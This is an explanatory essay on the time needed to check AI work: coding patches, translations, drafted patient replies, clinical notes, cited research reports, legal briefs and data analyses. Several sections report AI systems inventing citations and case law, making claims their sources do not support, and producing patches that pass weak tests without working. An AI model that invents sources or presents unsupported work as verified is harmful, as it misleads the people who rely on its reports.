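METR's main result assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If they accepted a fifth of those patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. The acceptance rate for patches that passed would still be 39%, and those are the patches a team using tests as a filter would have to read.

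OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Later in 2026, it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers identified 249 in a separate review. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat.

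Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Weak tests also occur outside benchmarks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that only one in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow version, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked.

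### A worked example with two stages

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person 60 minutes. Forty of the patches fail the tests, and a person does those tasks by hand. The person then spends 15 minutes reading each of the other 60 patches and catches every fault. These numbers are invented, although the 60% pass rate is close to the one in METR's study.

Doing the 60 tasks by hand would take 60 hours, and reading the patches takes 15. The rest depends on the share of passing patches that are unacceptable, u, and on the time it takes to put each of those right, F. With H for the unaided time and V for the checking time, the average saving per passing patch is

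H − V − uF.

The last two columns of the table give the total saving if the person starts from scratch (F = 60 minutes) and if they repair the patch in a third of the unaided time (F = 20), as METR's rough estimates suggest.

| Passing patches that are unacceptable | Reading time per acceptable patch | Hours saved, starting again | Hours saved, repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 min | 45 | 45 |
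| 20% | 19 min | 33 | 41 |
| 40% | 25 min | 21 | 37 |
| 60% | 38 min | 9 | 33 |
| 80% | 75 min | −3 | 29 |

METR's maintainers rejected about 61% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment for human patches. The unadjusted figure better reflects a reviewer's workload, because a strict reviewer who sends back a decent patch still creates more work. At a 60% rejection rate, a person who starts again on every rejected patch saves only 9 of the 60 hours, while someone who can repair the patches saves 33. The time spent dealing with a rejected patch therefore matters more here than the reading time.

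Skipping the reading would save another 15 hours, but at a 60% rate the team would merge 36 unacceptable patches. Some would just be untidy, while others wouldn't do what the user had asked.

With the tests as a filter, the person also doesn't have to read the 40 patches that failed, which would take 10 hours. But each correct patch among those 40 means an hour of unnecessary work. The filter saves time overall if fewer than 10 of the 40 are correct, a threshold of 25%, which is the checking ratio, V/H. METR's one problem in 27 is well below it, but a project with tests as narrow as the ones OpenAI describes could exceed it. Its developers would then do better to look at why a patch failed before discarding it.

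A team could put an AI reviewer between the tests and the person. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, reported in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), three in four maintainers said they already use AI tools to help vet contributions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers on 90 patches, many of them plausible but wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, though its comments identified the defect in 16 of them. A person could have caught those 16 by reading the comments as well as the verdicts, but that would have taken more time.

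### Evidence on 2026 models

No one appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the original data and argued that acceptance rates hadn't risen since early 2025, because a flat line predicted them better than a rising one. The data cover only five models, so this is weak evidence in either direction. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the METR study, expects gaps of this size to close fast.

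The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes coding agents. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and defined what would make a patch mergeable, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that grading combines tests with a list of weighted requirements, and that a patch scores zero if it fails any essential one. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the launch in June 2026, scored about 13% on the hardest tasks, according to Latent Space. That score can't be compared with METR's 39%, because Cognition selected those tasks for difficulty and the score isn't a merge rate.

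Cognition claims that FrontierCode wrongly accepts 81% fewer patches than SWE-bench Pro does. Each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that will grade many models, but no team could spend that long on a single patch.

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for terminal programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. This is one person's impression of one project, and someone still has to find what is wrong with a roughly right fix.

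Maintainers may also be harder to satisfy in their everyday work than in METR's study, because they often know or suspect that AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found them less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the automated checks. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. Existing tests should be especially useful for refactoring, because the program's behaviour shouldn't change, but they can't show whether the code has become easier to work with.

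## Editing drafted text: translations and replies to patients

Automated tests can rarely check translations and letters, so someone usually has to read every line. How long that takes depends partly on what the reader can compare the draft with. A translator can check it against the original text, but a doctor approving a reply to a patient may need to search the medical record as well as read the patient's message to see whether the reply is right.

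### Correcting a machine translation

Post-editing means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Translators check and repair the draft in one pass, so post-editing time covers both. *Time Is Effort* (2025) cites studies from before large language models (Guerberof, 2009; Plitt and Masselot, 2010; Green and colleagues, 2013) as evidence that post-editing can be faster than translating from scratch and can also produce a better translation.

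*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) gave 300 professional translators a total of 1,800 tasks, which they did either with one of 13 language models or in a control group. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made translators 12.3% faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would cut a 60-minute task to a little under 50 minutes. Grades also rose by 0.18 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so translators don't seem to have saved time by accepting worse drafts. These figures compare stronger models with weaker ones and don't show how much time a translator saves by using a model at all.

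The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. Like newcomers to a codebase, they may have more time to save but be less able to spot errors in a draft.

In *Extending CREAMT*, professional literary translators spent significantly less time editing a language model's translation than translating from scratch, and the results were about equally creative. The edited translations also differed little in creativity from the unedited machine translations.

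How much people edit also depends on their professional background. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators correcting machine-translated abstracts made about 8 edits per 100 words, while language-technology experts made more than 18. The paper suggests that the translators were following the usual post-editing guidelines. But edit counts are a poor measure of checking time, because a translator who compares 300 words with the original and finds nothing wrong makes no edits but still spends several minutes checking.

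### Why the original text helps

Suppose an English leaflet tells patients to take no more than two tablets a day, and the Italian draft gives the limit as three. A translator with both texts can spot the mistake in seconds without knowing anything about the drug. Someone with only the Italian would have no reason to doubt the fluent instruction. The two texts also run in the same order, so the translator can easily find the matching sentence and see if the draft has left one out.

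In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 serious errors of this kind in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, for example by changing numbers and negating statements. Of the 42 professionals in the study, 24 did the timed editing. They saw the original and the draft in two columns, and each worked through 8,744 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts.

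Some of the editors saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The highlights covered most of the planted errors, which implies that those translators had noticed them. This is encouraging, although a few dangerous errors could still remain in a medical text.

Highlighting suspicious words didn't reliably save time. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights took up to twice as long with them on biomedical texts, and the same share were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Speed depended more on the individual translator than on highlighting. The fastest Dutch translators got through more than 300 characters of English a minute, or roughly 1.2 seconds per word. Nobody in the study translated from scratch, so these checking times can't be compared with the time to produce a translation.

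### Replies to patients: more reading, less typing

Many hospitals let patients send messages through their online medical records. In the systems described here, a language model drafts a reply, and the clinician chooses whether to start with the draft or a blank page. Software logs record reading time, from when the clinician last opened the message to when they started a reply, and writing time, from then until they sent it.

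Two early studies used GPT-4 drafts in 2023. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors in San Diego to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 doctors who got none. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the five weeks before and after 162 clinicians at Stanford got drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) later analysed 919 replies at a Dutch academic hospital. The Dutch times in the table compare replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft with replies that clinicians started from a blank message.

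| | San Diego, 2023 | Stanford, 2023 | Netherlands, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +21.8% | +6.7 s (not significant) | 53 s, against 34 s |
| Writing time | −5.9% (not significant) | +5.1 s (not significant) | 74 s, against 88 s |
| Total time | Not reported | +11.8 s (not significant) | 153 s, against 157 s (not significant) |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | Not reported | 54 words, against 34 |
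| Use of drafts | Not reported | 20% | 58% started with one; 25% kept at least a tenth |

The Dutch results show the shift most clearly. Clinicians who used a draft spent 19 seconds longer before starting the reply and 14 seconds less writing it. These are medians, so they don't add up exactly to the totals. Lijo calls this "moved time". Before they had drafts, one group of doctors in San Diego typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing. Applying the table's percentages to those times gives about 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of writing, though the 4 seconds could easily be chance.

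The Dutch comparison probably makes drafts look faster than they are, because it includes only replies where the clinician found the draft worth keeping. Another 302 replies, where clinicians started with the draft but discarded nearly all of it, took 171 seconds, 14 more than replies started blank. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 163 seconds for a reply that started with a draft, slightly longer than starting blank. Clinicians who started blank also had the draft on screen, so their times don't show how long a reply takes when no draft is shown.

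Replies that used a draft were about 60% longer. By a rough calculation, clinicians took 2.8 seconds per word with a draft and 4.6 without, but this faster rate is a gain only if the extra words are useful. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues point out that a longer reply can reassure a patient or make the important part harder to find, and they didn't ask patients whether they preferred the longer replies.

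Better drafts could save much more time. If every draft were good enough to send after the 53 seconds of reading, a reply that takes 157 seconds from a blank page would be about three times as fast, compared with the measured speedup of 1.03. The threefold estimate assumes that 53 seconds is long enough to check the draft, which the study didn't test.

### Drafts that nobody uses

Drafts can also take up time when nobody sends a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York for ten months. The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages got no response. The professionals used 19.4% of drafts overall, and use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the prompts.

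Suppose 100 messages arrive, each with a drafted reply, and a doctor replies to 20 of them and uses the draft for four. If glancing at each draft takes five seconds, the doctor spends 500 seconds on drafts, so each one used would have to save 125 seconds to make up for that time. At the Dutch hospital, writing a reply from a blank page took 157 seconds. Drafting replies only to messages likely to need one would save much of the time spent looking at drafts.

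Later studies have not settled whether drafts save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts published between 2023 and 2025. In live trials, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden. At Stanford, mental workload scores fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale while the time stayed about the same. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group, but editing a draft may well be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch.

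Clinicians in the early trials used GPT-4, so drafts from newer models might need less editing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from three small models that a hospital could run itself with replies written by clinicians. When the models were given minimal instructions, only 7% of their drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, and the drafts contained 26% of what the clinicians had written. The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information.

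Taken literally, those figures mean that a clinician would delete 93% of the draft and write three-quarters of the reply from scratch. Clinicians would probably edit less than that, since they may accept a suitable reply that differs from the one they would have written. Adapting the models to clinicians' writing styles reduced the estimated editing by 26%, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). That estimate comes from comparing texts, so it doesn't show how many minutes a clinician would save. Tim Burdick, a doctor who worked on the study, doesn't expect the system ever to reply to patients without a clinician editing the draft first.

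### Notes written after a visit

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note for the medical record. The evidence that they save time is stronger than it is for drafted replies, perhaps because notes take longer to write than replies. In simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that writing notes took 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. Visits were also shorter on average, including the time spent reviewing and editing the note, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

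In real clinics, how much time digital scribes appear to save depends heavily on the comparison. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study in which 12 dermatologists cut their documentation time by 22%, from 90 minutes a day to 70. In a group of 3,442 physicians, scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. But non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe may account for only about 12 seconds of the 30-second fall.

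Two newer results are more favourable. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* links scribes to 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient, or about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. The study adjusted for differences between patients but didn't randomly assign the scribes, and it counted only documentation done during the shift. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports a study at several sites where clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled appointments, a saving of just under 3% of the scheduled time. It also describes a randomized trial in which two scribes improved clinicians' well-being and one also reduced their workload scores.

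The same review warns that scribes can invent or omit information. Clinicians were present for the conversation, so they can check the note against their own memory. They might notice an invented symptom when they read the note, but an omission is harder to catch because they have to remember what is missing. A transcript would help, but a 20-minute conversation doesn't match a short note sentence by sentence, as two versions of a translation do.

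### Judging tone and judging facts

A 2023 experiment on business writing found a much larger saving. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals tasks such as writing press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Half could use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for their second task. That half averaged 11 minutes less than the control group's 27, a saving of about 40%. Graders who didn't know which work involved ChatGPT rated that half's work 0.45 standard deviations higher.

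Participants spent little of that time checking. A third of those offered ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text. That would be a checking ratio of about 0.12, not counting any reading they did before pasting. People who edited for longer didn't get better grades, and ChatGPT users' work scored no higher on average than ChatGPT's raw output.

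The tasks didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang considered testing factual accuracy, but thought it would make the tasks artificial or cost too much in fact-checking. The experiment therefore can't show whether such quick edits would let false statements through. Noy told Winn (2023), in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, that the gain would be smaller in real work because people need time to check facts and write prompts. On these tasks, 11 minutes of fact-checking would cancel out the time saved.

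Readers can judge from the text alone whether an email is polite or a press release is persuasive, but they often need other sources to check whether the contents are true. One of the San Diego drafts began by telling a patient that the doctor was glad their knee pain had improved, which anyone could check against the patient's message. The draft then suggested a possible X-ray of the patient's elbow, which took medical judgement to assess. It also stated that no test results were available, which the doctor could confirm only in the record. The doctor kept the first sentence and rewrote the rest, advising an examination before any X-ray.

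Drafted replies seem to be better at tone than at information. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed 139 drafted replies to general medical messages. Building rapport was a strength in 51% of them and a weakness in 19%, while delivering information was a strength in 27% and a weakness in 40%. A clinician who approves a draft because it sounds kind and professional could therefore miss problems with the information it gives.

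None of the three studies in the table counted errors in the replies that clinicians sent, so they can't show whether the extra reading was enough to catch mistakes. Other research suggests that even experts can miss errors when a computer proposes the answer. The clearest evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review calls it plausible that fluent writing makes people even more likely to accept a wrong answer, but found no studies that tested this directly.

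Hospital records could help measure how many errors in AI drafts reach patients. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) assembled 146,681 sets of records from Stanford, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. Reviewers could use such records to find false statements in the drafts and count how many remained in the replies.

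## Reports with citations: checking claim by claim

Several companies sell *deep research* agents that search the web and write a report with citations. Such a report should be easier to check than a drafted reply to a patient, because each claim links to its source, while a clinician may have to search the patient's record for the facts behind the reply. Anyone relying on the report still has to check whether each source exists, whether it is a good source that supports the claim, and whether the agent left out an important one.

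Suppose a city asks an agent whether to buy electric buses. The agent's report claims that they cost 30% less to maintain than diesel buses and cites another city's transport agency. The reader can open the link in seconds, but finding the passage takes longer. The 30% may cover only the first two years, when the buses were under warranty. To judge the source, the reader has to find out who measured the costs and whether the manufacturer paid for the study. And the reader won't learn from the cited page that three other cities found no saving.

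### Links that don't work

A program can do most of the first check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents and found that 5% to 18% failed to open. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, models invented 3% to 13% of their links, but some of those pages may once have existed, because the archive is incomplete.

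The deep research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented links, about 15 of the 113 in each report. OpenAI's agent invented one or two of its 41. Both agents date from 2025. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link checker and let them correct their own citations, fewer than 1% of the final links were confirmed dead. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. Most of those pages exist, but someone may have to open them to be sure.

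### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
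|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

So a reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject has learned little about whether the claims hold up. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links in the table, but about half of its claims failed the last check.

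When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed relevant throughout.

These rates may make the models look worse than they are. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the link may not have been meant to cover. And a claim can still be true even if its cited page doesn't support it. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. All of these models now have successors.

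Judging reports by the number of supported citations, rather than the share of citations that are supported, can make long reports look better. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent had the most supported citations, an average of 111 per report, but a noticeably larger share of Perplexity's citations were supported.

People usually agree on whether a source supports a claim when they have the source in front of them. For *DEER* (2025), two people with master's degrees or similar experience checked 100 cited claims. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training sorted 148 statements from legal answers into four categories and agreed on 88.5% of them.

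This kind of check misses some claims. *GANDR* mentions claims of absence, such as "no court has ruled on this", which may have no page to cite. A program that splits a report into separate claims can also miss some, as people do. In *FactReview* (2026), students with reviewing experience listed the claims in scientific papers and found only 68% of them on average.

### Minutes per claim

Few studies measure how long people take to check a claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that annotators spent 294 hours on 5,856 judgements, or about three minutes each. The annotators checked claims from chatbot answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. The researchers gave them up to ten web pages for each claim, and they had to record the passage that settled it. They had more to read than someone opening a single link,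 but they didn't have to search. Two other people rechecked 50 of the claims using the recorded passages, and all three verdicts matched on 94% of them.

Checking is much faster when a citation points to the specific words that support a claim. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) timed three annotators checking claims in summaries of English news stories, with 255 claims for each of three systems. They took 31 seconds per claim when the citation pointed to a passage and 14 seconds when it pointed to part of a sentence. With Guan's own system, which splits the sources into single claims before writing the summary, they took 9 seconds. This system needs about 65 extra seconds of computing per summary, but compared with passage citations, it saves a checker about that much time over three claims.

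The annotators' agreement was 0.68, lower than in *DEER*, so a quick check isn't always conclusive. Precise citations can also lead readers to miss context. If the bus report linked straight to the sentence with the 30% figure, a reader could confirm it in nine seconds without seeing the paragraph about the warranty.

AI can also help with checking. In *FactReview*, students reviewing papers found 5.6 known problems per paper in 95.6 minutes. Students who first got an AI-written report on the paper's claims found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, including the time to read the report and check its evidence. Only ten students took part, and each condition had 36 reviews.

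### Poor sources and missing ones

A program can do an initial check of source quality. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, including government sites, newspapers and listed companies. A filter like this would quickly flag many of GPT-5.1's links, 18% of which went to the discussion site Reddit in one of Rao and colleagues' tests. But a domain is only a rough guide, because a manufacturer's website may be the best source for the price of a bus and a poor one for how long its battery lasts. Someone who knows the subject can often judge a source at a glance, while anyone else may need to look up its authors, funding and data.

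According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the cited passage, to the source's reliability. Even a benchmark that did would start from the sources the agent had chosen to cite.

To find out what is missing, the reader has to search as if writing the report: choose search terms, go through the results, read the promising ones and decide whether any of them changes the conclusion. The reader skips only the writing. Most search results are not useful. Niwa and colleagues' annotators used 667 of 10,011 candidate pages as evidence, or about one in 15, though some of the others may have been relevant but redundant. At that rate, a reader would have to look at about 300 pages to find 20 useful ones, which would take five hours at an assumed minute per page.

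A second search allows a rough estimate of how much the first one missed. Suppose the bus report cites 40 relevant sources. An independent search finds 30, of which the report already cites 24, or 80%. If the report cites the same share of all relevant sources, there are 40/0.8 = 50 in total, and the agent missed about ten. The estimate will be too low if both searches used the same search engine, because they will tend to miss the same pages.

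An agent can also leave out a disagreement between sources it has read. Guan tested systems on 245 news stories whose sources contradicted one another. Guan's system reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 18% for an ordinary model, which typically gave a single figure as if the sources agreed. A reader who checked that figure against its citation could find it fully supported.

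### Sixty claims and a sample of ten

Suppose the bus report has 60 cited claims and would take a person 16 hours to write, including 8 to find and read the sources. The table shows how long it would take to check every claim.

| Time per claim | Total time | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds (Guan, with his system) | 9 minutes | 0.01 |
| 31 seconds (Guan, passage cited) | 31 minutes | 0.03 |
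| 3 minutes (Niwa and colleagues) | 3 hours | 0.19 |
| 10 minutes (assumed, for long documents) | 10 hours | 0.63 |
| 3 minutes, plus repeating the search | 11 hours | 0.69 |

At three minutes per claim, checking the citations takes less than a fifth of the time needed to write the report. If the checker also repeats the search, the maximum speedup falls from 5.3 to about 1.5, even if specifying the task and waiting take no time.

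At the rates in Onweller and colleagues' test, about 14 of the 60 claims would lack support if Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the report, and about 31 if GPT-5.4 did. If correcting each unsupported claim or finding a better source for it takes ten minutes, that adds another 2.3 or 5.2 hours.

Checking ten claims chosen at random would take only half an hour. If D of the 60 claims are unsupported, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

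C(60 − D, 10) / C(60, 10),

where C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten claims from n.

| Unsupported claims in the report | Chance that all ten sampled claims hold up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 14 | 5% |
| 31 | 0.03% |

If all ten claims are supported, the reader can be fairly confident that fewer than a quarter of the report's claims are unsupported, but the report could easily contain six that are. If the decision to buy the buses depends on one wrong figure, the sample will miss it five times out of six. If one of the ten is unsupported, the report could contain as many as 22 unsupported claims by the same 5% standard. Checking a sample of the claims also can't show which sources are missing.

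It makes sense to check the most important claims first. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and the rest were mostly background. If the bus report were similar, it would have 15 claims that directly answered the question, and checking them all would take 45 minutes. How many of the others to sample depends on how serious an error would be.

### Invented cases in court filings

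In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief in a New York trademark dispute that cited 60 cases. Fourteen of them didn't exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Looking up all 60 would have taken an hour, assuming a minute each. Checking ten at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Feldman instead put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

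Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors two days after the filing. The list included at least 13 cases that didn't exist and eight real ones that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted. Feldman replied that he had given up his subscription to a legal database because of the cost. He later admitted that he did have a way to look cases up, according to extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

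One of his later filings cited a case at "908 F.3d 49", meaning page 49 of volume 908 in a series of court reports. That page exists, but it belongs to an unrelated criminal appeal. A program that tested only whether the page existed would have accepted the citation, so an existence check also has to match the case name.

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote that she didn't oppose using AI for legal research, but that Feldman had refused to verify his filings. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, which lost the case without a ruling on its defence. In October she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59. The amounts that National Law Review gives imply that MacMull claimed about 73 hours of work at $575 an hour, compared with the hour that Feldman saved. The 73 hours include time spent on the fee request itself.

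*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Lawyers were involved in 587 of the US cases and people representing themselves in 885.

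These numbers don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Some of the growth may come from courts and opponents checking citations more closely. The database includes warnings as well as penalties.

Invented citations are the most common type of error in the database, followed by problems such as misrepresented rulings and false quotations, according to Social Science Space. This may be partly because it's easy to prove that a case doesn't exist. A checker has to read a real case to show that it doesn't support an argument, so more of those errors probably go unnoticed. Output from specialist tools also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

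### Reports passed on unchecked

MacMull and the court did the checking that Feldman had skipped. Colleagues can also be left to do the checking when someone forwards an AI-written report without reading it. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab published a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40% said they had received some in the previous month. It came mostly from peers, but 18% went from staff to their managers. Respondents estimated that dealing with each instance took an average of one hour and 56 minutes.

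Nobody timed them, and people probably remember the worst cases best. They may also have blamed AI for poor work that a person wrote. The estimate doesn't separate checking from repair, such as asking the sender to explain or redoing the work. Colleagues sent each other bad reports before AI, so some of those two hours may not be extra time. METR's developers couldn't tell whether AI had sped up or slowed down their own work, and judging the effect of someone else's AI use is harder.

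Other surveys give very different figures. Accounting Today reports that 48% of finance professionals told the software company Sage that they spend at least 15 hours a week on verification. In a survey by Foxit, which sells document software, ordinary users said they spend three hours and 50 minutes a week reviewing AI output, slightly more than the three hours and 36 minutes they thought AI saved them. The two companies asked different people different questions, and both sell products to businesses that worry about verification.

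The total time spent checking also depends on how many people receive the report. If the sender of the bus report skips a three-hour check and six colleagues each spend an hour deciding whether to trust it, the group spends six hours, twice as long as the sender would have. Each colleague has time to check only about 20 of the 60 claims, so some may go unchecked unless the colleagues divide them up.

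## Data analysis: checking the numbers and the choices behind them

A reader can check a cited claim against the page it came from, but when an agent calculates a figure from a company's own data, the checker has to go back to the data and the agent's steps. The checker needs to establish whether the code did what the user intended, whether the figures are right, and whether the analysis was appropriate. That last question depends on which records the agent left out, how it defined its terms and which method it chose. Simple arithmetic is often enough for the first two checks, but the third takes knowledge of the subject. An analysis can pass the first two and still give the wrong answer.

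### A wrong total and a misleading average

Suppose an online shop asks an agent what last month's 1,000 orders were worth and which of its two couriers, North or South, delivers faster. One table lists the orders and their values, and another lists the parcels. The agent *joins* the tables, which means matching rows that have the same order number. An order that went out in two parcels then appears twice, each time with its full value:

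| Order | Value | Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40 | A |
| 102 | 120 | B |
| 102 | 120 | C |

These two orders are worth 160, but the value column adds up to 280. In the full data, 100 orders with a combined value of 12,000 were each sent in two parcels, so the agent reports a total of 72,000 instead of 60,000. The code runs without an error, but the joined table has 1,100 rows for 1,000 orders, and its total doesn't match the total in the original orders table. Anyone who compares either pair of numbers will find the fault in about a minute.

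The agent fixes the join and turns to the couriers. It can't calculate delivery times for orders with no delivery date, so it drops those orders.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 500 | 500 |
| Orders with a delivery date | 480 | 400 |
| Average delivery time for those orders | 4.0 days | 3.0 days |
| Average if the other orders arrive after 15 days | 4.4 days | 5.4 days |

The agent concludes that South is a day faster. But it dropped 120 orders that had no delivery date because they hadn't arrived yet, and 100 of them were with South. If they all arrive after 15 days, South is about a day slower.

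Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this fault, because the 880 orders the agent used and the 120 it dropped add up to 1,000, and the averages are correct for the orders they cover. Someone has to ask why the dates are missing. A person who deals with the couriers might think to ask this immediately if the agent mentions the 120 orders. Otherwise, the checker first has to find the rule in the code that drops them.

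This third check can take most of the checking time. Suppose an analysis would take three hours by hand, including an hour of deciding what to count and how. Comparing totals and looking up a few orders might take 15 minutes, a checking ratio of 0.08. Rethinking every decision as well adds another hour and raises the ratio to 0.42. The speedup ceiling then falls from 12 to 2.4, even if specifying the task and waiting take no time.

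### Reconciling, recalculating and tracing records

This example uses three kinds of quick check. *Reconciliation* compares a figure with another that should match it, such as the total in the accounts. *Recomputation* calculates the figure again by a different method. A *spot check* traces a few records between the original data and the result.

Reconciliation is certain to reveal the double counting, because the extra rows change the total, but it misses errors that don't. For example, if the agent credited 50 of South's orders to North, the shop's total would still be 60,000. Looking up ten random orders would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 50.

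The direction of a spot check also matters. Someone who picks ten of the original 1,000 orders and looks for them in the courier analysis has a 72% chance of picking at least one that the agent dropped. Someone who traces ten orders from the analysis back to the original data will never find a dropped order. A checker who finds a missing order still has to realise that leaving it out was a mistake.

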